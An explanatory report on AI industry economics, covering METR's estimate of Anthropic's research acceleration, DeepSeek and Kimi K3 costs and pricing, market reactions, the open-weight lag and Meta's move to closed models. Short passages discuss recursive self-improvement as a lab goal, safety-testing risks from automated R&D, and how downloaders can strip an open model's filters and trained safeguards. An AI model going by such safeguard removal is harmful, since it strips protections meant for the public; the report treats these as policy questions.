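Buyers will pay a lot for coding tools because the alternative is a programmer's time. OpenAI's use of its own tools gives an idea of the amounts. By mid-August 2026, its median researcher was using more than $600 of coding-agent output a day at API prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Over 250 working days, those rates come to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million, though the computing costs OpenAI less than the list price.

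Coding also helps to build the next model, because much of AI research consists of writing software, running experiments and finding out why they failed. A lab can sell better coding, just as it can sell better legal advice, but better coding can also speed up the lab's own research, including its work on legal advice.

Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa, a researcher at the nonprofit evaluator METR, argues (2026) that coding agents alone must therefore have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. This assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before, which is doubtful when a model writes most of them. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

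### How much faster is Anthropic's research?

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data and held about 15 interviews. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

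The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Unreleased models matter to this result because, as Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the public models alone could show a single jump at Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted to selected organisations, and otherwise unchanged progress. Anthropic finished training three further models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

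METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If that guess is right, Anthropic would have moved at 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help, instead of twice its old rate.

Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. In informal polls, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats this as very weak evidence, partly because a faster employee does not make the whole company equally fast. A standard formula shows why. If AI speeds up a share f of the work by a factor s and leaves the rest unchanged, then

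overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If AI does 55% of the work 12 times as fast, the overall speed-up is 1 / (0.45 + 0.046), or about 2. Even if that 55% took no time, the speed-up would only be 2.2, because researchers would still have to wait for the other 45%, such as long experiments that need scarce chips. To go much faster, a lab has to automate more kinds of work.

The estimate depends heavily on METR's choices of method. Other reasonable choices gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). When METR included other developers' models, it got 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look too steep. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other labs do.

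The index also favours tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes. Both would exaggerate the acceleration. Outsiders can't settle the question, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Some acceleration is likely, but the evidence Anthropic published doesn't show how large it is.

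### Research speed as a competitive asset

Rivals can copy a visible product like Claude Code within months, but they can't see which research Anthropic has automated or how. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions by saying that the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and that disclosing them might help others go faster.

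Anthropic has made this part of its case to investors. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or using models to build better models, and the company expects to lose to rivals if it fails. The end point would be recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously. Anthropic wrote that it had not reached that point and that doing so was not inevitable.

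OpenAI is pursuing the same advantage. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents was doubling roughly every month, which fits OpenAI's own chart. Willison read the chart as showing median use of about $50 a day in April, $150 in June and $600 in late August, with a steep climb from late July. He guessed that staff had just gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. In total, agents were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday by mid-August, up from less than one before June.

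These measures track how much work agents do but not how much they discover. Someone had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents did very little high-level planning. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI also had much more computing power than in 2025, so some of that increase would have happened anyway.

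If one lab's research ran at twice the old rate and another's at one and a half times, the first lab's lead on the capability index would grow by about 3.5 points every six months, assuming an old rate of 14 points a year. No such gap appeared among public models in November, when Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra nearly tied. Either both labs were speeding up by similar amounts, or the faster one had not released its more capable models.

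Faster research makes safety harder to manage because testing takes calendar time. If research moves twice as fast, as much progress happens during a six-week test as used to happen during a twelve-week one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold. AI agents can speed up safety research too, but tasks that can be checked automatically speed up first, and many safety questions can't be checked that way.

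Anthropic's public position is hard to reconcile with its business plan. In September Amodei called on labs to slow the growth of capabilities, and in November the company delayed its next training run by at least six weeks. But if Anthropic believes it will lose without automated research, a slowdown makes commercial sense only when its rivals slow down too.

### Narrower specialists

Some companies specialise more narrowly than Anthropic, with models or systems that do only one kind of work. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, released a model called SWE-1.5 in October 2025. Cognition built it by training an open-weight model further on programming, which avoided the cost of pretraining. The company reported that SWE-1.5 scored about 40% on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with about 44% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and produced output 13 times as fast. However, much of that speed came from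 specialised Cerebras chips, which could also run a general model. Cursor, which makes programming software, released its own coding model the same month and also advertised its speed.

The German company DeepL trains translation models. In July 2024 it reported that language experts preferred its translations 1.7 times as often as GPT-4's in blind tests. DeepL ran these tests itself, and GPT-4 is now a very old model. Its business also depends on features around the model, such as customer glossaries and translating documents while keeping their layout.

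Whether such a model pays for itself depends on volume:

tasks needed to break even = cost of specialised training / saving per task

A company that spent $5 million training a specialized model and saved 25 cents per task compared with a general model would break even after 20 million tasks, or 200 days at 100,000 tasks a day. It may never recover its money if general models become much cheaper before then, as they did within 75 days when GPT-6.2 Sol followed GPT-6 Astra. Specialized models therefore best suit companies with a huge number of similar tasks, customers who notice every second of delay, or private data that general labs lack.

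A specialist is in a weaker position when the task needs reasoning that improves with every new general model. Axiom Math specialises in mathematics that a computer can check. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026), it announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Dozens of AI agents completed the checked version in 24 days. A month earlier, Anthropic had published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which its agents wrote in 11 days under one researcher. The two jobs differ in size, so the times don't show which company is better, but general models can clearly now do this kind of work.

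In November 2026 OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general models could design new proteins using reasoning and code. In laboratory tests, about 11% of the designs bound to their targets. Biology had seemed safer for specialist firms because protein designers use models trained on biological data. In OpenAI's work, the general model took over the planning and used specialised models as tools to help supply sequences and choose candidates. A specialist firm can still earn money by supplying such tools, but the general lab then deals with the customer and can replace a tool when a better one appears.

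## DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3: low-cost and open-weight models

Cognition could build its coding model without paying for pretraining because another developer had published an open-weight model. Chinese labs now supply most of the strongest open-weight models, though not always cheaply. When DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, it charged about one twenty-seventh of OpenAI's price for o1. Eighteen months later, Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the top of the rankings, but on many tasks it cost nearly as much to use as an American model.

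### How DeepSeek cut its costs

DeepSeek, an affiliate of a Chinese hedge fund, built R1 by further training V3, a general model it had released a month earlier. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 671 billion parameters for V3, of which the model uses 37 billion (5.5%) for each token. In most layers, a router scores how well the token matches each expert, a separate block of parameters. The layer runs only the highest-scoring experts and combines their outputs, giving more weight to the better matches.

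Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token. V3's pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens therefore needed about

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

A model that used all 671 billion parameters for every token would need 18 times as many calculations, though it would probably also be more capable. V3 must still keep all its parameters in memory, because the next token may need any of the experts. At one byte per parameter, they take up 671 GB, more than eight H100 chips can hold. This memory requirement favours providers with enough customers to keep that many chips busy.

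The experts also have to handle similar amounts of work, or some chips sit idle waiting for others. Developers usually add a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but this makes the model slightly worse at its main task. DeepSeek relied mostly on an adjustable bias added to each expert's score. Suppose a token scores 0.80 with expert A and 0.75 with expert B, and A is overloaded. The software lowers A's bias a little after each training step. Once the bias reaches −0.06, A's adjusted score is 0.74 and the token goes to B. The bias affects only the choice of expert, and the weight given to an expert's output still depends on the original score.

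V3 kept the compressed attention cache of DeepSeek's previous model, which lets each chip serve more customers at once. DeepSeek also did much of the training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take half the memory of the usual 16-bit ones.

Another saving came from multi-token prediction, in which the model learns to predict the next two tokens instead of one. This lets it learn more from the same text. When the model is running, it can treat the second prediction as a guess and check it in the next step. If 85% of the guesses are right, each step yields 1.85 tokens on average.

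DeepSeek turned V3 into R1 using reinforcement learning much like the simple version described for o1. Each training step covered 32 questions, and the model wrote 16 answers to each. DeepSeek compared each answer's score with the average for that question, so it didn't have to train a second large model to estimate what score to expect.

| Test | R1 | o1 (December 2024 version) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 79.8% | 79.2% |
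| Codeforces (percentile) | 96.3 | 96.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 30.1% | 47.0% |

These scores come from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because the o1 API was hard to access from mainland China. R1 matched o1 where reinforcement learning helps most but fell well short on factual knowledge, which a model has to learn in pretraining.

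### What the training figures include

DeepSeek is known for reporting low training costs of $5.576 million for V3 and $294,000 for R1. It calculated both figures by multiplying GPU-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour for an Nvidia H800 chip.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extending the context window to 128,000 tokens | 119,000 | $238,000 |
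| V3: later training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero, a trial model trained by reinforcement learning alone | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Data for R1's fine-tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |

Training V3 and then R1 comes to $5.87 million, and R1's $294,000 is only 5% of that. R1 was built on V3, so quoting $294,000 alone as the cost of a frontier reasoning model is misleading. The V3 figure leaves out earlier research and all the experiments with designs and data. The R1 figure leaves out preparatory experiments on a smaller model, which used a different type of chip. Neither figure includes salaries. V3's later training looks especially cheap because V3 learned some of its reasoning from an early R1-series model, whose cost is not in V3's total.

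DeepSeek reported that V3's final training run took 2.8 million GPU-hours, which is consistent with outside calculations. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas for training compute to predict that a model like V3 would need about 2.5 million. Other estimates of V3's cost range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. Estimates that high probably include chip purchases or research spending, which are relevant to valuing a company but not to calculating the cost of a single run.

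Stanford's AI Index estimated that the training compute for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B cost $170 million, about 30 times V3's figure. Llama uses all 405 billion parameters for every token, 11 times as many as V3, and Meta trained it on a similar amount of text. V3's mixture-of-experts design therefore explains most of the gap. Low-precision arithmetic and different assumptions about chip prices could explain much of the rest.

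R1's low price mattered more to customers than its training cost. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) lists R1 at $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens, against $15 and $60 for o1-preview. R1 was even cheaper than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which cost $3 and $15 and did not reason at length. The price gap with o1 reflects OpenAI's profit margin as well as DeepSeek's efficiency. R1's licence also let anyone run the model and sell access to it, so competition between hosts would keep its price close to the cost of renting chips.

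### From V3 to V4.1

| Model | Total parameters | Parameters used per token | Pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 (December 2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion |
| V4-Flash (preview, 2026) | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion |
| V4-Pro (preview, 2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion |
| V4.1-Flash (September 2026) | 552 billion, plus a 196-billion-parameter lookup memory | 8 billion when reading, 16 billion when writing | 45 trillion |

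By the six-operations rule, V4-Pro took about three times as much computation to pretrain as V3, while V4-Flash took about a quarter less than V3. Yet *DeepSeek-V4* reports that V4-Flash's base model beats the base model of V3.2, an improved V3, on most of the company's internal tests. DeepSeek was getting more capability out of each operation, though it chose the tests used in the comparison.

With V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek focused on reducing the computation and memory needed to read input, because agents read far more than they write. Most prompt tokens pass fully through only the lower half of the model's layers, and the upper half builds its attention cache from the lower half's output. This nearly halves the computation needed to read a prompt. Layers also share cache entries, so the part of the cache that grows with the text takes 890 bytes per token, or 0.9 GB for a million tokens. That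 is a quarter of the figure for V4-Flash and 1/437 of the figure for DeepSeek's first model.

DeepSeek dropped multi-token prediction from V4.1-Flash's pretraining and instead trains a separate guessing component afterwards. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that the base model matches V4-Pro's in knowledge, reasoning and coding with a third of the parameters. The company estimates that the finished model can complete over 95% of real-world tasks, a figure that is hard to accept as stated. It acknowledges that the model trails much larger models on scientific work that needs expert knowledge, and the best closed models on images.

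Customers benefit from these savings. A version of V4-Flash from 31 July 2026 scored 50 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index at about 2.8 cents per task. In a chart that Willison discussed, models with similar or lower scores cost ten times as much. An October version of V4.1-Flash outscored Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Mistral Large 4 on *JFinBench* (2026), a set of Japanese financial certification exams. Both of those models have about a trillion parameters, roughly twice as many as V4.1-Flash.

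### Kimi K3, an open-weight model at a near-frontier price

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights under its own licence ten days later. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion for each token, nearly three times as many as DeepSeek V3 uses. Its router activates 16 of 896 experts, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026).

K3 scored 57 on the Intelligence Index, 13 points more than K2.6, and ranked third. Moonshot conceded in its announcement that K3 still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, according to PYMNTS's *Moonshot Halts New Kimi K3 Subscriptions as Demand Overwhelms Compute*. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) found that K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12.

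Moonshot raised its price along with the score. K2.6 had cost $4 per million output tokens and K3 cost $15. Taboga compares K3 with its rivals on price, speed and the cost of running the whole Artificial Analysis test suite:

| Model | Input and output price | Output tokens per second | Cost of the test suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $10 and $50 | 73.4 | $5,631 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5 and $25 | 57.6 | $3,753 |
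| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 and $30 | 68.7 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | $3 and $15 | 32.9 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | $1.40 and $4.40 | 176.8 | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 | $2 and $6 | 52.0 | $640 |

K3's output price was half Sol's, but running the suite on K3 cost only 29% less because it generated so many tokens. It generated about 130 million, compared with 63 million for the median model. At $15 per million, those tokens cost $1,950, or four fifths of the bill. K3 was also the slowest of the six models and cost 3.8 times as much to test as Grok 4.5, which was only slightly less capable.

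K3's cost advantage over Sol may be even smaller than 29%. Artificial Analysis (2026) put the average cost per task at $0.94 for K3 and $1.04 for Sol, a difference of 10%. The two calculations probably weight the tests differently. On AA-Briefcase, a set of long office tasks, customers would have chosen K3 for its quality rather than for a low price. It came second only to Fable 5 but cost $10.57 per task, more than Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis found a few days later that K3 took an average of 56 minutes per task, about two and a half times as long as Fable 5.

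### When demand outran Moonshot's chips

Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions on 19 July, three days after the announcement, according to Caixin's *Kimi K3 Demand Surge Forces Moonshot AI to Pause Sign-Ups* (2026). The company said that requests in the first 48 hours had brought its computing cluster close to its limit, and that it would reserve the capacity for existing subscribers (TechNode, 2026). Anthropic had rationed Fable 5 for the same reason a month earlier. A lab that is short of computing capacity can therefore lose sales when demand for its model is highest.

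Publishing the weights partly makes up for Moonshot's shortage of computing power. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* points out that Moonshot benefits from other companies' computing power because they can serve the customers it has to turn away. However, Moonshot gives up much of the revenue from those customers, and few hosts can run a model this large. Even at half a byte per parameter, K3's weights take up 1.4 TB, which would fill the memory of 18 H100s, and processing prompts requires more.

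American labs also responded quickly. Within days Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook K3 on the Intelligence Index, and price cuts followed. Some commentators suspect that American labs hold back finished models to answer releases like K3. Taboga notes that no public evidence confirms this, and a release that was already due would look the same from outside.

### How the stock market reacted

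Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, compared share prices around the two releases:

| | R1 (24 to 27 January 2025) | Kimi K3 (15 to 17 July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | not listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not listed | −35.1% |

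The American market fell by almost the same amount after R1 and K3, but different companies took the largest losses. Taboga reads R1 as news about the cost of making AI. If a lab could train and run a strong model for so little, the world might need fewer chips, so chipmakers' shares fell. K3 offered no similar saving, but it added another supplier of near-frontier models, which hurt labs that sold similar models and little else. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had been the highest-scoring open-weight model until K3 arrived. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also build open-weight models, but they have other large businesses, and none of their shares fell more than 1.3%.

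Taboga presents these figures as a description, not an estimate of what the releases caused. They are raw price changes, whereas an ordinary event study subtracts the return a share would probably have earned anyway, given the movement of the whole market. Both windows overlapped with an earnings season, and the July one also overlapped with a wider fall in semiconductor shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Those events could have made the effect of a release look larger or smaller than it was, so the declines aren't an upper limit on that effect.

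The choice of window is another weakness. R1 came out on 20 January, but the window starts on the 24th because market commentary dated the reaction to that day. Choosing the days when prices moved makes a reaction easier to find. V3's cost figure had been public since late December without causing a crash, so investors were either slow to notice it or reacting to something else, such as the sudden popularity of DeepSeek's app. Zhipu and MiniMax had no listed shares in January 2025, so it is unknown whether R1 would have hurt their share prices as much.

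The explanation for Zhipu is still convincing. Its shares fell 35% in two trading days while Alibaba's fell less than 1%, so the cause was probably bad news specific to Zhipu, and K3 was the obvious candidate. The fear behind Nvidia's fall in 2025 turned out to be wrong, at least over the following year. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion in the quarter ending in April 2026. Cheaper tokens may have increased demand for chips because people found more uses for AI, though the AI boom had other causes too.

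### How far behind are open and Chinese models?

Most estimates of open-weight models' lag behind the frontier fall between three and seven months. Sources for these estimates include Epoch AI, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026).

| Comparison | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
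| Open and closed models, Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) | 3 months | Epoch AI, October 2025 |
| Open and closed models, ECI | 4 months | Epoch AI, May 2026 |
| Chinese and American models, ECI | 7 months on average since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Intelligence Index | 3.4 months | yaroslavvb, June 2026 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro and the best closed models, reasoning | 3 to 6 months | *DeepSeek-V4*, June 2026 |
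| Open and closed models, cyber capability | 4 to 7 months | AISI, summer 2026 |
| Open and closed models, cyber capability | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI, October 2026 |

General indices show the shortest lags, and they rely on well-known benchmarks that developers can tune their models for. Less familiar tests tend to show a longer lag. Open-weight models were about seven months behind on Epoch's test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture in photographs. The Decoder reports that Chinese models also consistently trail American ones in a time series on cyber security from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, though both are improving.

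Most of these estimates measure the time since a closed model first reached an open model's current score. When the frontier has just jumped, this lag understates how far behind open models are, and they may need longer than the lag to catch up. Epoch's four-month lag in May corresponded to a gap of 8 points, which the closed frontier takes nearly seven months to gain at its recent rate of 14 points a year. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model only 3.4 months old, but Claude Fable 5 was already 9 points ahead.

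It is less certain whether the lag is shrinking. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in cyber capability through most of 2025, so its later range is an improvement. Over a similar period, the lag Epoch measured on the ECI grew from three months to four. The lag has clearly shrunk over a longer period. DeepSeek V3 matched GPT-4o after about seven months on a composite of benchmarks by the research firm SemiAnalysis, while Chinese models had once been as much as 14 months behind on the ECI. Chinese models and open models are also different groups, since Alibaba has kept Qwen4-Max closed and some American and European developers publish weights.

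### Why the followers stay so close

Efficiency is the best-documented explanation for DeepSeek's low prices, because anyone can download its models, count their active parameters and measure how fast they run. According to SemiAnalysis, Moonshot claims that K3 turns training compute into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2, but outsiders can't check that without details of its training runs. Chinese labs also benefit from public investment funds and vouchers for computing power. Taboga warns against concluding from this support that any particular low price is subsidized, because efficiency, commercial strategy and state support are hard to separate.

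Published research helps every lab that reads it. K3's compressed attention cache, for example, follows DeepSeek's design. DeepSeek used Muon, a procedure for adjusting a model's parameters, for V4 after *Kimi K2* (2025) described training a trillion-parameter model stably with a variant of it. R1's training method spread even further. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, thought it might have inspired almost all work on reinforcement learning for language models in 2025, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. American labs can read the same papers but publish less of their own work, so openness should help the followers more than the leaders.

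Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, is the most disputed explanation. OpenAI researchers reportedly suspected that DeepSeek had used their models' outputs to train R1. DeepSeek told *Nature*'s reviewers that R1 had not copied reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It added that V3's training data came from the web and would have included some AI-generated text. One reviewer, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, could not rule out copying but noted that other labs had got good results from DeepSeek's training method without it. Distillation is therefore not needed to explain R1, though it remains possible.

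In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of extracting about 16 million exchanges from Claude through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed about 3.4 million of these exchanges to Moonshot and said they targeted coding, tool use and agentic reasoning, the areas where K3 later did best. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied that it used such data to train K3.

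*DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to pass R1's abilities on to six smaller models built by Alibaba and Meta. Moonshot allegedly collected 3.4 million exchanges, more than four times as many, so they could have made a real difference. But DeepSeek's examples contained the full reasoning, which American labs hide or summarise.

Copying also works less well on long tasks. If a model trained by imitation has a probability ε of departing from its teacher's path at each step, the probability that it departs at least once in T steps is

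1 − (1 − ε)^T

K3 averaged 83 turns on the long office tasks. If it had only learned to imitate a teacher model, a 1% chance of departing from the teacher's path at each turn would have led it off the path in 57% of the tasks, and it would not have learned from the teacher how to recover. K3 came second on that test, so Moonshot must have done a good deal of reinforcement learning. A lab could still use distillation to give a model a better start. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why K3 did much worse on cyber exploits than its general scores would suggest, since a distilled model tends to be strongest on what its developer asked the teacher about.

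Distillation is also an ordinary training technique. To build V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding, then had a single student model write its own attempts and learn from the specialists' predictions. Learning from its own mistakes helps the student avoid much of the problem with imitation. The technique works best for a lab that owns the teacher models, because an API doesn't normally reveal a model's full predictions.

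The evidence about chips is the weakest. US officials had suspected DeepSeek of holding H100s in breach of export controls. DeepSeek reported using 512 H800s for R1 and 2,048 for V3, and Nvidia confirmed that it had delivered the H800s before restrictions took effect. DeepSeek's papers are not enough to rule out that it also had smuggled chips or rented chips in other countries. Such chips would have let it run more experiments, but they would not change how much computation V3's final training run needed.

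Efficiency and published research are therefore enough to explain most of R1. Distillation may also have contributed to K3, but nobody outside the companies can say how much.

### Who uses open-weight models?

Taboga estimated weekly traffic on the routing service OpenRouter:

| Week beginning | All models, tokens | Closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
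| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 trillion | 0.34 trillion | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 trillion | 4.61 trillion | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 trillion | 13.19 trillion | 23% |

In the year after R1, the four American labs' share of traffic fell by only two percentage points. It fell sharply in the first half of 2026, when their traffic almost tripled while all other traffic grew nearly sixteenfold. Customers moved once several cheap models could handle agents' work, which uses huge numbers of tokens. R1 alone had not been enough to move them.

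A lab's share of tokens can differ from its share of spending because models are priced differently. A 2025 study of OpenRouter found average prices of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones. At those prices, and counting all other traffic as open, the four labs' 23% of tokens in July 2026 would have brought in about 70% of the spending. Prices have changed since the study, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how the American labs could lose most of the traffic on OpenRouter while their revenue was growing fast. OpenRouter's users can also switch models unusually easily, and many large companies buy directly from a lab or a cloud provider.

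The startup Lindy reportedly switched all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars. Some customers can't use a Chinese company's service at any price, because they need a supplier they can hold liable or worry about Chinese laws on access to data. Australia banned DeepSeek's products from its federal government systems in February 2025. Customers can keep their data from the developer by running the weights on their own servers, but then they have to supply the chips and staff.

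Downloads are a poorer measure of use, because one person can download a model many times and never run it. R1 had 10.9 million downloads on Hugging Face by September 2025, the most of any open-weight model there.

### Safety after release

A developer can't recall weights once others have copied them. OpenAI could replace GPT-5.6 Sol when a test exposed dangerous behaviour, but DeepSeek can't do the same for people who run R1 on their own machines. DeepSeek's own service uses a separate filter to check conversations for risks, but anyone who downloads the model can leave the filter out. Users can also remove the safeguards trained into the model, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes.

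The lag therefore matters for safety. If open models reach a dangerous cyber capability four to seven months after closed ones, defenders have about that long to prepare before attackers can use it without a company monitoring them. AISI warned that the shorter lag leaves defenders less time, according to The Decoder. A closed lab that restricts access to a risky model gains a few months of protection, but this helps only if someone uses the time to fix the weaknesses the model can find.

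Openness also has safety benefits. R1 is thought to be the first major language model to go through peer review, and Tunstall argued that without this kind of disclosure it is very hard to judge whether a model is risky. Researchers can examine an open model's internal workings without the developer's permission. Cyber defenders can also run it on private data, and Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fend off a cyberattack.

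## Meta's move from open to closed models

Meta's Llama models were the best-known open-weight models until those from Chinese labs overtook them. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, its first model without downloadable weights, and in July it began charging for access. By mid-October it had published the weights of two other Muse models but kept its strongest ones closed.

### Why Meta gave Llama away

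Meta announced the first Llama in February 2023 and offered the weights only to approved applicants. A week later someone leaked them. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) reports that Meta first tried to get the leaked copies taken down, but in July let anyone download Llama 2.

By July 2024 Meta had a commercial case for openness. NZ Herald's *Meta releases open source AI model* points out that Microsoft and Google could sell AI through their large cloud businesses, while Meta had no such business. Meta hoped that companies without their own AI would build on Llama, much as phone makers build on Google's Android. In a letter that month Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, compared closed models to Apple's app store, whose fees and rules had long frustrated him. He also argued that researchers and regulators can scrutinise open models more easily.

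Meta earns its money from advertising, and AI models are an input to the products that carry the ads. If good models are free, Meta's rivals earn less from selling theirs, and outside programmers have a reason to write tools for Meta's. Chip and software companies also tune their products to a popular model, which makes it cheaper for Meta to run. Meta had to train a model for its own apps anyway, so the training bill hardly affects the decision to publish:

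net gain from publishing = savings and extra revenue elsewhere − lost sales of the model

Suppose Meta spends $2 billion a year running a model, and improvements by outside developers cut that by 10%. Publishing the model would save Meta $200 million a year, and it would lose no sales if it wasn't selling the model.

### Llama 4 and a year without a release

Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025. Zuckerberg said the goal was to build the world's leading AI and open source it. NDTV's *Meta Launches Llama 4* (2025) reported more than a billion total Llama downloads. Users were disappointed. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta later admitted using specially tuned versions for its published benchmark results. Critics alleged that the training data contained benchmark answers.

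In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and made Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, its own chief AI officer. Meta then offered researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Life After Llama*. Meta's next model came 368 days after Llama 4. In that time OpenAI released five major models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4.

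The new group closed most of the gap. Muse Spark scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, against 18 for the larger Llama 4 model, Maverick. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 led with 57, according to VentureBeat.

| Model | Release | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | 5 April 2025 | Published |
| Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | Closed |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 July 2026 | Closed |
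| Muse Glimmer | 10 August 2026 | Published |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 2 September 2026 | Closed |
| Muse Wonder and Wonder Full | 12 October 2026 | Closed |
| Muse Spark Open | 15 October 2026 | Published |
| Muse Ember | 9 November 2026 | Closed |

Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) is the source for the date of Muse Spark 1.3. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) explains that Meta distilled Glimmer, a small model with 30 billion parameters, from a larger Muse model and released it under a permissive licence. Glimmer runs on a single graphics card.

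Muse Spark Open is much larger, with 816 billion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion for each token. Meta announced it in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). It appears to be Muse Spark 1.2, which Fortune (2026) described as Meta's most advanced model on the market in August, when the company promised to release its weights. By the time Meta did so, it was selling Spark 1.3 and had launched Wonder three days earlier. Competitors therefore got a model that Meta had already replaced, though it was at most 14 weeks old.

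### Why Meta closed its best models

Meta opened its first paid API in July 2026, according to *Meta Sparks A Price War*. Until then, the lost-sales term in the formula above was close to zero. After the launch, every company that hosted a free Meta model was a potential competitor. Meta's costs had also risen. It planned to spend $60 billion to $65 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, and Quartz (2026) put its total capital spending for 2026 at $115 billion to $135 billion. Published weights also help rival labs. DeepSeek, for example, had used Llama models to spread R1's reasoning abilities.

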